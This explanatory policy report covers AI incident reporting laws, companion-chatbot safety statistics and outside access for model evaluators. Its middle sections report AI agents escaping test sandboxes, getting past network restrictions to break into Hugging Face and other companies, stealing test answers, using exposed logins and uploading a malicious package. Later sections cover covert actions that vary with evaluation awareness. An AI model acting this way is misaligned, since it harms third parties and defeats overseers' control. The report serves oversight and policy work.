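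That number depends on how well OpenAI's system detects such conversations. The system can miss people who are at risk and flag people who aren't, such as a novelist writing about a character's death. OpenAI says it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the estimate significantly.

Suppose the 0.15% is simply the share of users that the system flagged. Recall is the share of real cases that the system catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. Then

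true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

OpenAI's announcement gives neither error rate, so the rates in this table are illustrative. Every row is consistent with the same 1.2 million flagged users.

| Recall | False-positive rate | True number of people | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.2 million | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 2.4 million | 100% |
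| 80% | 0.05% | 1.0 million | 67% |
| 80% | 0.10% | 0.5 million | 33% |
| 80% | 0.14% | 0.1 million | 7% |

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 800,000 false alarms here, just as an accurate filter can block mostly legitimate requests when harmful ones are rare. OpenAI may already have corrected its estimate for such errors. A regulator should ask whether it did, and request the error rates and the sample of conversations OpenAI used to measure them.

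The total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people came back every week, to more than 60 million, if they were different each week. The weekly figure also doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

No one can calculate the number of bad answers from OpenAI's test results either. The updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would be wrong, because OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were likely to go badly. Experts also disagree about what counts as a good answer. When clinicians rated responses about mental health, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

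### What authorities have demanded

On 10 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots, when used as companions, affect children and teenagers. The FTC's announcement lists Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, test and monitor for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, and use what people tell their chatbots.

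The companies had 45 days to answer after receiving the orders, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. More than a year later, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. It usually publishes a report after such studies, but this can take years (Claims Journal, 2025).

The FTC has since opened a separate investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and confirmed it on 30 September 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) links the investigation to growing concern about serious risks from AI. Unlike the 2025 study, which has no specific law-enforcement purpose, the investigation could lead to penalties. The agency plans to request information from the companies and the research non-profit METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI,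 Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion chatbots: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The companies had to explain how they protect children from harms such as sexual content and encouragement of suicide. The Commissioner can publish summaries of the answers, as it has done after questioning social media companies.

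From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. Operators must also describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online, without personal information.

These counts will have the same weakness as OpenAI's 0.15% figure. A company with a sensitive detector could report more referrals, and so look worse, than one that misses most people in distress. Knowing the number of users and the detector's error rates would make the comparison fairer, but SB 243 doesn't require operators to report either.

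*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) notes that SB 243 also lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. A lawsuit can bring one person's full conversations into court, in far more detail than any annual total. State lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), so more reporting duties may follow. If each state defines a reportable conversation differently, nobody will be able to add the totals together.

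The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some regular reporting. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers content moderation only for the parts of Claude's service that fall under that law.

### What the logs miss

Developers can count only the abuse they detect, and people who misuse AI often use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. In February 2026, OpenAI again warned in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that abusers may use different models at different stages. Each company then sees only some of the steps, which may look harmless unless the companies share what they know.

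Companies also choose which cases to publish. Some of the most precise figures in Anthropic's September report are about Chinese competitors copying its models, which threatens its business as well as public safety. The evidence may be sound, but the space a company gives a problem does not reliably show how common the problem is.

Strong safeguards can push misuse to places where it is harder to see. Apart from one case of copying, none of the abuse in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards on those models may work well, Anthropic may have missed some abuse, or the abusers may have gone elsewhere. Some evidence supports the last explanation. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers blocked such work on stronger ones.

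The largest gap in these records is the use of open-weight models. One person in China who was writing software to help attack air defences used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network, and Anthropic could see only the work that went through Claude. If someone does everything on their own copy of an open-weight model, no developer has logs, and the authorities may find out only if they seize the computer or someone files an incident report about the harm.

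## How are incidents reported, and what goes unreported?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during testing, and California interpreted its law as not requiring a report. Most of what the public knows about that break-in, and about similar ones that summer, comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

### What the laws count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". All three states define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

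- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that one event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

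The EU's definition is wider. The AI Act's list of serious incidents, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report these to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but the Act doesn't set a number of days. The deadlines in the table come from the voluntary Code of Practice, which also lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

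The European Commission's *Article 73* separately requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients, to report incidents. Companies will probably file few reports under it before the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Serious incidents involving systemic-risk models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
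| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Usually the national authority where the incident occurred |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
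| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires incident reports to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) require the same information.

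The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, calls for much more. In the first report, the developer names the victims, describes the chain of events and says what it has done in response. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the developer must submit a final report analysing the root cause, including the inputs the model received and the outputs that led to the harm. If a model had attacked a hospital, officials in Brussels could learn why from these reports, while officials in Sacramento might learn only that it had happened.

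None of the three states will release individual reports, because their laws exempt these reports from public-records requests. Each state will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Very few companies train models this large, so the states may have to leave out a lot to keep readers from guessing which company a total refers to.

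### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing open-weight models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack and, on 16 July, disclosed it, describing more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

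On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with its usual cyber filters off. The models left the test environment and took the test answers from Hugging Face's production database, although nobody had told them to attack a real company.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The wording of the law mostly explains why.

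The clause on model weights doesn't cover this incident. The agents were trying to get test answers, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any theft of a frontier model's weights or any injury.

SB 53's clause on catastrophic risk specifically mentions a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. The agents arguably did both, but the damage was too small to fit the clause, since nobody died and nothing suggests losses anywhere near $1 billion.

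OpenAI arguably lost control of its models as well, but that counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

This leaves the deception clause, which doesn't require any harm but has several conditions that must all hold:

- **Did the models use deception against OpenAI?** They got round its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that public accounts don't establish whether the agents tried to hide this. They may simply have used every means available to finish the task.
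- **Did they subvert OpenAI's controls?** Almost certainly, since OpenAI had restricted their network access and they got past the restriction.
- **Was this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour?** KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to see whether models would deceive their developer or attack a real company. Their reading is closer to the wording, which excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself.
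- **Did it demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the actual damage was so far from a catastrophe. There is an argument on the other side, though. OpenAI itself called the incident unprecedented and said it implied that capabilities seen in tests carry over to real systems.

The state's answer is therefore the safer reading, though a lawyer could contest it. The larger problem is that someone must investigate what the agents did and why before anyone can apply the deception clause with confidence, and a regulator would normally expect to learn those facts from the report.

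California nearly had a broader rule. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* indicates that late amendments added a requirement of death or injury to the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control. Without that requirement, the July break-in would have been much harder to leave out. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that choosing a narrower law had been a mistake.

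The public would have learned little from a mandatory report under California's SB 53, because the form requires only a few sentences and the report would have been confidential. OpenAI's voluntary post was more informative than anything the law could have required it to publish.

The EU's rules come closer to covering the case. OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for reporting one. But the Act's list of serious incidents doesn't include cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI could argue that a breach counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms. It is also unsettled whether the Act applies to models still in testing, such as the research prototype. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but its public posts in July don't mention a report to the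 AI Office.

### What the companies disclosed that summer

When KQED covered the break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed a failure to contain a model. KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers might have had failures they had not disclosed. Within two months, Meta and Google DeepMind had confirmed incidents. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google DeepMind's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

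Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September, all of which happened during cybersecurity tests. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned and did not accept the false briefing as a full excuse, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which don't include the one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported.

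The finding on concealment also affects whether Anthropic had to report the incident. If the models hid nothing, they probably did not deceive Anthropic, and the only clause of SB 53 that doesn't require harm would not apply. The finding may well be right, but the company that investigates an incident also produces the evidence on whether it had to report the incident, and SB 53 doesn't require any official to check that evidence.

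First accounts of an incident can also be incomplete. A week after its original post on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. By then it had brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to assess the models' behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the Hugging Face incident.

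If so, a stricter law might not have revealed the earlier break-outs any sooner. In all three states and under the Code, the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to believe it occurred. A developer that doesn't monitor its tests closely therefore has less to report.

Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would still need to know about the July case, including how strongly the instructions pushed the models towards such behaviour, how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the attack, and whether there were earlier warning signs. For the summer overall, the most important missing figure is the number of test runs in which nothing went wrong, though the AI Security Institute gave it for its own July exercise. A developer that reports four incidents could have had them in 40 runs or 400,000, and a regulator would respond very differently in each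 case.

### Databases built from the news

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with public collections. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, lets anyone submit a link to a news story or other public account of harm involving AI. Editors check the submission and either add it to an existing incident or open a new one. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated. Its software searches news worldwide for articles about harm or possible harm from AI and groups those that describe the same event.

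Both collections depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Journalists report on failures in a famous company's chatbot, but usually not on those in a little-known supplier's billing software. A chatbot inventing a legal case made headlines the first time, but probably won't after it has happened hundreds of times. The collections can also easily miss events in countries with a small or restricted press, and failures that victims never connect to AI. For example, a patient who receives the wrong dose may not know that a model suggested it.

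For these reasons, a rising number of entries doesn't establish that AI is becoming more dangerous. Roughly,

number of entries = number of uses × harmful events per use × share of those events that reach the press

Suppose that in one year the use of AI doubles, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and press coverage triples. The database would gain three times as many entries as the year before (2 × ½ × 3), although AI had become safer to use and the number of harmful events had not changed.

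The count also depends on what someone treats as one incident. The AI Security Institute's July exercise could be counted as one incident, as 10 (one for each run) or as 19 (one for each action). In November, California's governor referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests, which could have been right or wrong depending on the unit.

Collections of incident reports are better for finding kinds of failure than for measuring them. A hospital about to buy a transcription tool can look up how similar tools have gone wrong elsewhere. A regulator can check whether a supposedly unforeseeable accident has happened before.

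### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and close calls in confidence to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), their regulator. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. If a pilot files within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty for an unintentional violation. The scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents, which airlines must report under separate rules.

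The law has no separate system for reporting AI near misses. The Code of Practice defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", but it asks for data on near misses only in reports on serious incidents that did happen. SB 53 has no category for them. Under its definition of catastrophic risk, the Hugging Face break-in would be a near miss, since the agents behaved in ways the definition describes but did far less damage than it specifies.

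Aviation's reporting system would need some changes to work for language models. NASA can hide a pilot's identity because thousands of people fly similar aircraft, but a description of an unreleased model might identify its developer. Near misses are also harder to define for language models. Two aircraft passing too close to each other is plainly a problem, but a model that attempts a break-in during a hacking test is usually doing what the testers asked. A workable rule might count only actions that reach beyond the systems the testers had authorised.

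Even in aviation, voluntary reports don't show how often incidents happen, because pilots choose what to report. But airlines must report accidents, and the authorities know how many flights take off, so they can calculate an accident rate. AI regulators have neither a complete count of accidents nor a count of uses.

### Proposed repairs

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information.

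That wording would cover the Hugging Face case. It would probably miss a model that deceives its developer without touching anyone else's systems. In another case from July, an OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The wording might miss that case too, since posting to GitHub need not involve breaching anyone's security.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports the objection of Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, that monitoring and extra security would cost smaller developers more than they can easily afford and so protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI made a similar argument about compliance costs when it lobbied for fewer state rules in 2025. The objection has limited force as long as SB 53 applies only above its computing threshold,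 because a company that can pay for training on that scale can probably pay for monitoring. It would be stronger if lawmakers lowered the threshold.

In September, Governor Newsom took a different approach in Executive Order N-9-26, which asked California officials to consider a definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those developers had recently disclosed. But people disagree about what loss of control means. In Anthropic's four incidents, for example, the models were carrying out a hacking task that testers had given them, over an internet connection that testers had left open by mistake. A developer could say that it had lost control of its test setup and not of its model. Arnold and Llerena would let loss of control or deception trigger a report, but an incident could also be reportable without either.

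They propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas like biology and hacking, or security failures. They would also let agencies refine the list by regulation and conduct investigations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's new office will be able to make rules, though it could hardly use them to rewrite a definition in the statute.

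A broad reporting duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports and penalise the developers that test most thoroughly, since they find the most problems. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report most events periodically and be allowed to combine and anonymise some reports. They also propose a minimum standard for risk assessment, so that nobody gains by not looking for problems. This seems reasonable for minor events, but an organisation in Hugging Face's position needs to know within hours who is attacking it, and a quarterly summary would come too late.

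The officials' recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says they include wider incident reporting, independent checks throughout a model's development and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. If a report could lead to a shutdown order, a developer would have a reason to describe a doubtful event as harmless. Aviation reduced that problem by sending reports to a body that cannot punish anyone. California could do the same for near misses and keep its strongest powers for events that put people in immediate danger.

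The recommendations need legislation. California's new legislative session doesn't open until 7 December 2026, and Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bill. New York and Illinois would then have to amend their own laws for the three states to keep sharing a definition.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer. A company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation more easily. But a developer would have more to lose by admitting to a break-in that nobody had traced to it, which makes a clear duty to report more important.

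## Who runs the tests, and what are they allowed to see?

Three kinds of organisation test language models: developers, government testing institutes, and third-party evaluators, which belong to neither. The developer nearly always decides what the other two can see. In September 2026 leading developers promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with the same access as employees, but OpenAI's first such agreements give them considerably less access than that.

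### Three kinds of tester

| | Developer | Government testing institute | Third-party evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Training history, internal tests, usage logs, unreleased models | What developers share, plus intelligence about threats | What its agreement covers, often with expertise in one kind of risk |
| Who pays it | The company | Taxpayers | Donors, customers or the developer under test |
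| What it may publish | Almost anything, above a legal minimum | What its government and its agreements with developers allow | What its contract allows |
| What it can compel | Anything inside the company | Usually nothing | Nothing |

The developer's own team can see the most. It can test a model halfway through training, ask the engineers why a score fell, and search the records of how staff use unannounced models. But its employer loses money if a bad result delays a release.

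A government institute doesn't profit from a release, although its government may want the country's AI companies to succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release only because developers agree to it. Its US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. The EU AI Office can demand access by law, but it is a regulator as well as a tester.

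Nine countries and the EU compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 it issued guidance for third-party evaluators. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but the network can't grant its members access that a developer has refused.

Third-party evaluators include non-profits such as METR and SecureBio and security firms such as Irregular. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for leading AI developers, accepts that outside evaluators can confirm a developer's claims, bring independent methods and add expertise. It recommends using them "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the developer.

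### What each level of access makes checkable

Anyone can test the public product, which is enough to check what ordinary users get, such as whether a chatbot refuses a certain request or gives a wrong drug dose. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

A programming interface lets the tester's own software send requests to a named version of the model. Testers can add tools, write the standing instructions and repeat a task thousands of times, so they can check a failure rate or try to reproduce a published benchmark score. The developer's filters usually stay on, and the developer can usually see the requests.

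To check a claim that a model is *unable* to do something, testers need a version without safeguards, like those the AI Security Institute and SecureBio received. Testers can also run the same tasks with the safeguards on and then off to measure how much protection the safeguards add. Some developers let testers fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see how easily someone could restore behaviour that safety training suppressed.

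Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a product may show users only a summary of it. The raw text helps testers check claims about why a model did something. Suppose an agent uses a forbidden password and the developer says it misread the rule. If the agent stated the rule correctly in its chain of thought and then discussed a way around it, the developer's explanation is wrong. But models don't write down everything that affects their answers, so finding nothing suspicious in a chain of thought is weaker evidence than finding something.

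White-box access lets testers examine the model's internals, especially its activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces each word. Testers can build a detector, called a probe, for the pattern of activations that accompanies an idea such as "this is a test". They can also weaken that pattern, a technique called steering, and see whether the model still behaves well. This lets them examine the claim that good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use.

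Evaluators could know everything about a model and still not know what its developer does with it. With internal documents, logs and interviews with staff, they can check claims about the developer, such as that its monitors cover all internal use or that it reported its bad test results along with the good ones.

Testers don't always get these kinds of access in this order. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its internals without permission, but gets no access to the developer's records. An evaluator inside a company may read its test reports without ever examining the model's activations.

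### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, argued for deeper access in May 2026, together with the evaluation institute AVERI. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that could both deceive people and recognise tests might behave well during testing and differently after release, and testers who see only its answers could not rule this out.

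Apollo supports the argument with an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited o3's reasoning and measured how often the model took covert actions, meaning actions that secretly depart from what its developers or users intended. When they removed passages about whether it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers with an ordinary programming interface couldn't have run either comparison, because it doesn't let them rewrite the model's reasoning.

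Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, according to Apollo. When Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test. Probes and a tool that puts activations into words found unwritten signs of the same suspicion 6.5% of the time, and a newer Anthropic technique found them 16% of the time. Someone who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases.

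Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, all relevant tools, and model versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to use steering if the developer uses it in its own safety tests. The EU Code of Practice already counts the chain of thought and activations as part of adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators. Apollo would give outsiders the same access unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

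The figures are good evidence that testing only a model's outputs can make it look better behaved than it is, but weaker evidence that white-box access solves the problem. Tools for reading activations can mislead, and weakening one pattern may disturb others, so some of the misbehaviour seen under steering could be a side effect. Apollo would also benefit from rules that guarantee the access its work depends on. Still, Anthropic uses these methods on its own models, so they would probably also help outsiders check its conclusions.

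### Security, trade secrets and cost

A copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber filters would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies, and every outsider with access is another person they could bribe or hack. Apollo replies that sensitive work can take place in isolated, protected environments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its new pilot's rules for outside assessors, who can then work with a model without taking a copy away.

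Trade secrets are harder to protect, because people remember what they have seen. A rival could train its own model on raw chains of thought, and Anthropic's complaint about Alibaba suggests that developers have reason to worry about copying. Training methods may be even more valuable, and an evaluator might later take a job with a competitor. Confidentiality agreements help, as do cooling-off periods, which temporarily restrict such moves and are included in OpenAI's rules. But every confidentiality clause also limits what the public can learn.

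The developer's staff also have to set up the access, keep it running and answer the evaluators' questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. Since Apollo asks mainly for what in-house evaluators already have, the extra work should be modest for a large company, but a small developer might have no such tools to share. Apollo leaves the technical details of the secure environments to future research and doesn't discuss who would pay for them.

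### Evaluators inside the company

The break-ins of summer 2026 strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators access much earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose well before release. Testing a finished model also leaves out the procedures around it, such as how staff respond to a monitor's alarm.

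The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 defines an embedded evaluation as one in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. As examples of the approach, the Commission cites a white paper by the research organisation GovAI and an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. Nuclear safety has a similar arrangement, in which inspectors work permanently at the plants they oversee.

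The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), came out on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and GovAI's director of policy. They welcome the companies' promises and say that, for the resulting evaluations to be credible, evaluators should keep full editorial control, be able to speak directly to the company's board, be protected against retaliatory lawsuits, and have funding that continues after an unflattering report.

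OpenAI signed up four assessors in November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site finding out how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to earn a high score (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

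The terms in the right-hand column come mostly from statements by OpenAI and Apollo, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

| Issue | The letter's conditions | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
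| Redaction | Time-limited, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining the limits | Evaluators disclose their access and the terms of the evaluation | Apollo may explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions |

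Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

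One claim that OpenAI wants to make, and that Apollo will assess, is that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use, meaning that they haven't tried to work covertly against their developers. A single transcript showing an attempt would refute this, but to support it, Apollo would have to search a large share of OpenAI's internal records with a method that recognises subversion. If OpenAI picks the records, finding no subversion in them would be weak evidence about the rest. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it.

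Even with full access, evaluators with too few people or too little time could miss problems, and a developer could read their findings and change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises both possibilities. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly.

### Who decides what the report leaves out?

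Evaluators and developers agree that some redaction is necessary. For example, a report that explained exactly how to disable OpenAI's monitors would help attackers. The dispute is over who decides what to redact and on what grounds.

Apollo's agreement allows redactions of "confidential information", which could cover almost anything inside a company, including most of the evidence that a model misbehaved in training. The letter's list of grounds is narrower, but "critical interests in intellectual property" is also open to dispute. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction matters a great deal because readers of its report should at least learn that evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

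The rule on staff conversations could do more damage. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks. Unless Apollo can find the gap in the records, it needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said. There is a case for the rule, since an engineer may be mistaken and casual remarks should be checked before they are published. But evaluators could check them against other evidence, and the developer has an obvious interest in whether they are confirmed.

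In its call, the European Commission asks what publication rights would be reasonable, on what grounds and for how long a developer might be allowed to delay a report, and whether the report should state what it leaves out. It also asks how to settle disputes when evaluators want to widen an assessment. The AI Office hasn't taken a position on these questions. The answers could matter beyond the workshop, because the Code of Practice requires its signatories to use up-to-date methods, and the AI Office will have to judge which methods qualify.

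### How independent are the evaluators?

The AI Office plans to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published its response to their comments on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* defines independence as freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence, and the Office may still change its views.

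Qualifications and independence can conflict, because people learn to evaluate frontier models largely by working for the companies that build them or with those companies' permission. An evaluator with no such ties might have no relevant experience. If the Office scores the two qualities separately, it can at least see how much of one it is giving up for the other. It still has to decide how to credit work that evaluators did under confidentiality agreements and can't show to anyone.

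Goodfire shows how hard it might be to assign a score. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned the offer down. A company that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, but Goodfire has already refused a great deal of money to remain separate. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part in the pilot looks more like contract work than independent assessment, and OpenAI's description of the audience supports his view.

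Evaluators can also depend on one another. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum share board members, advisers and funders. For example, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another evaluation group, used to advise OpenAI. Much of the funding comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about human extinction.

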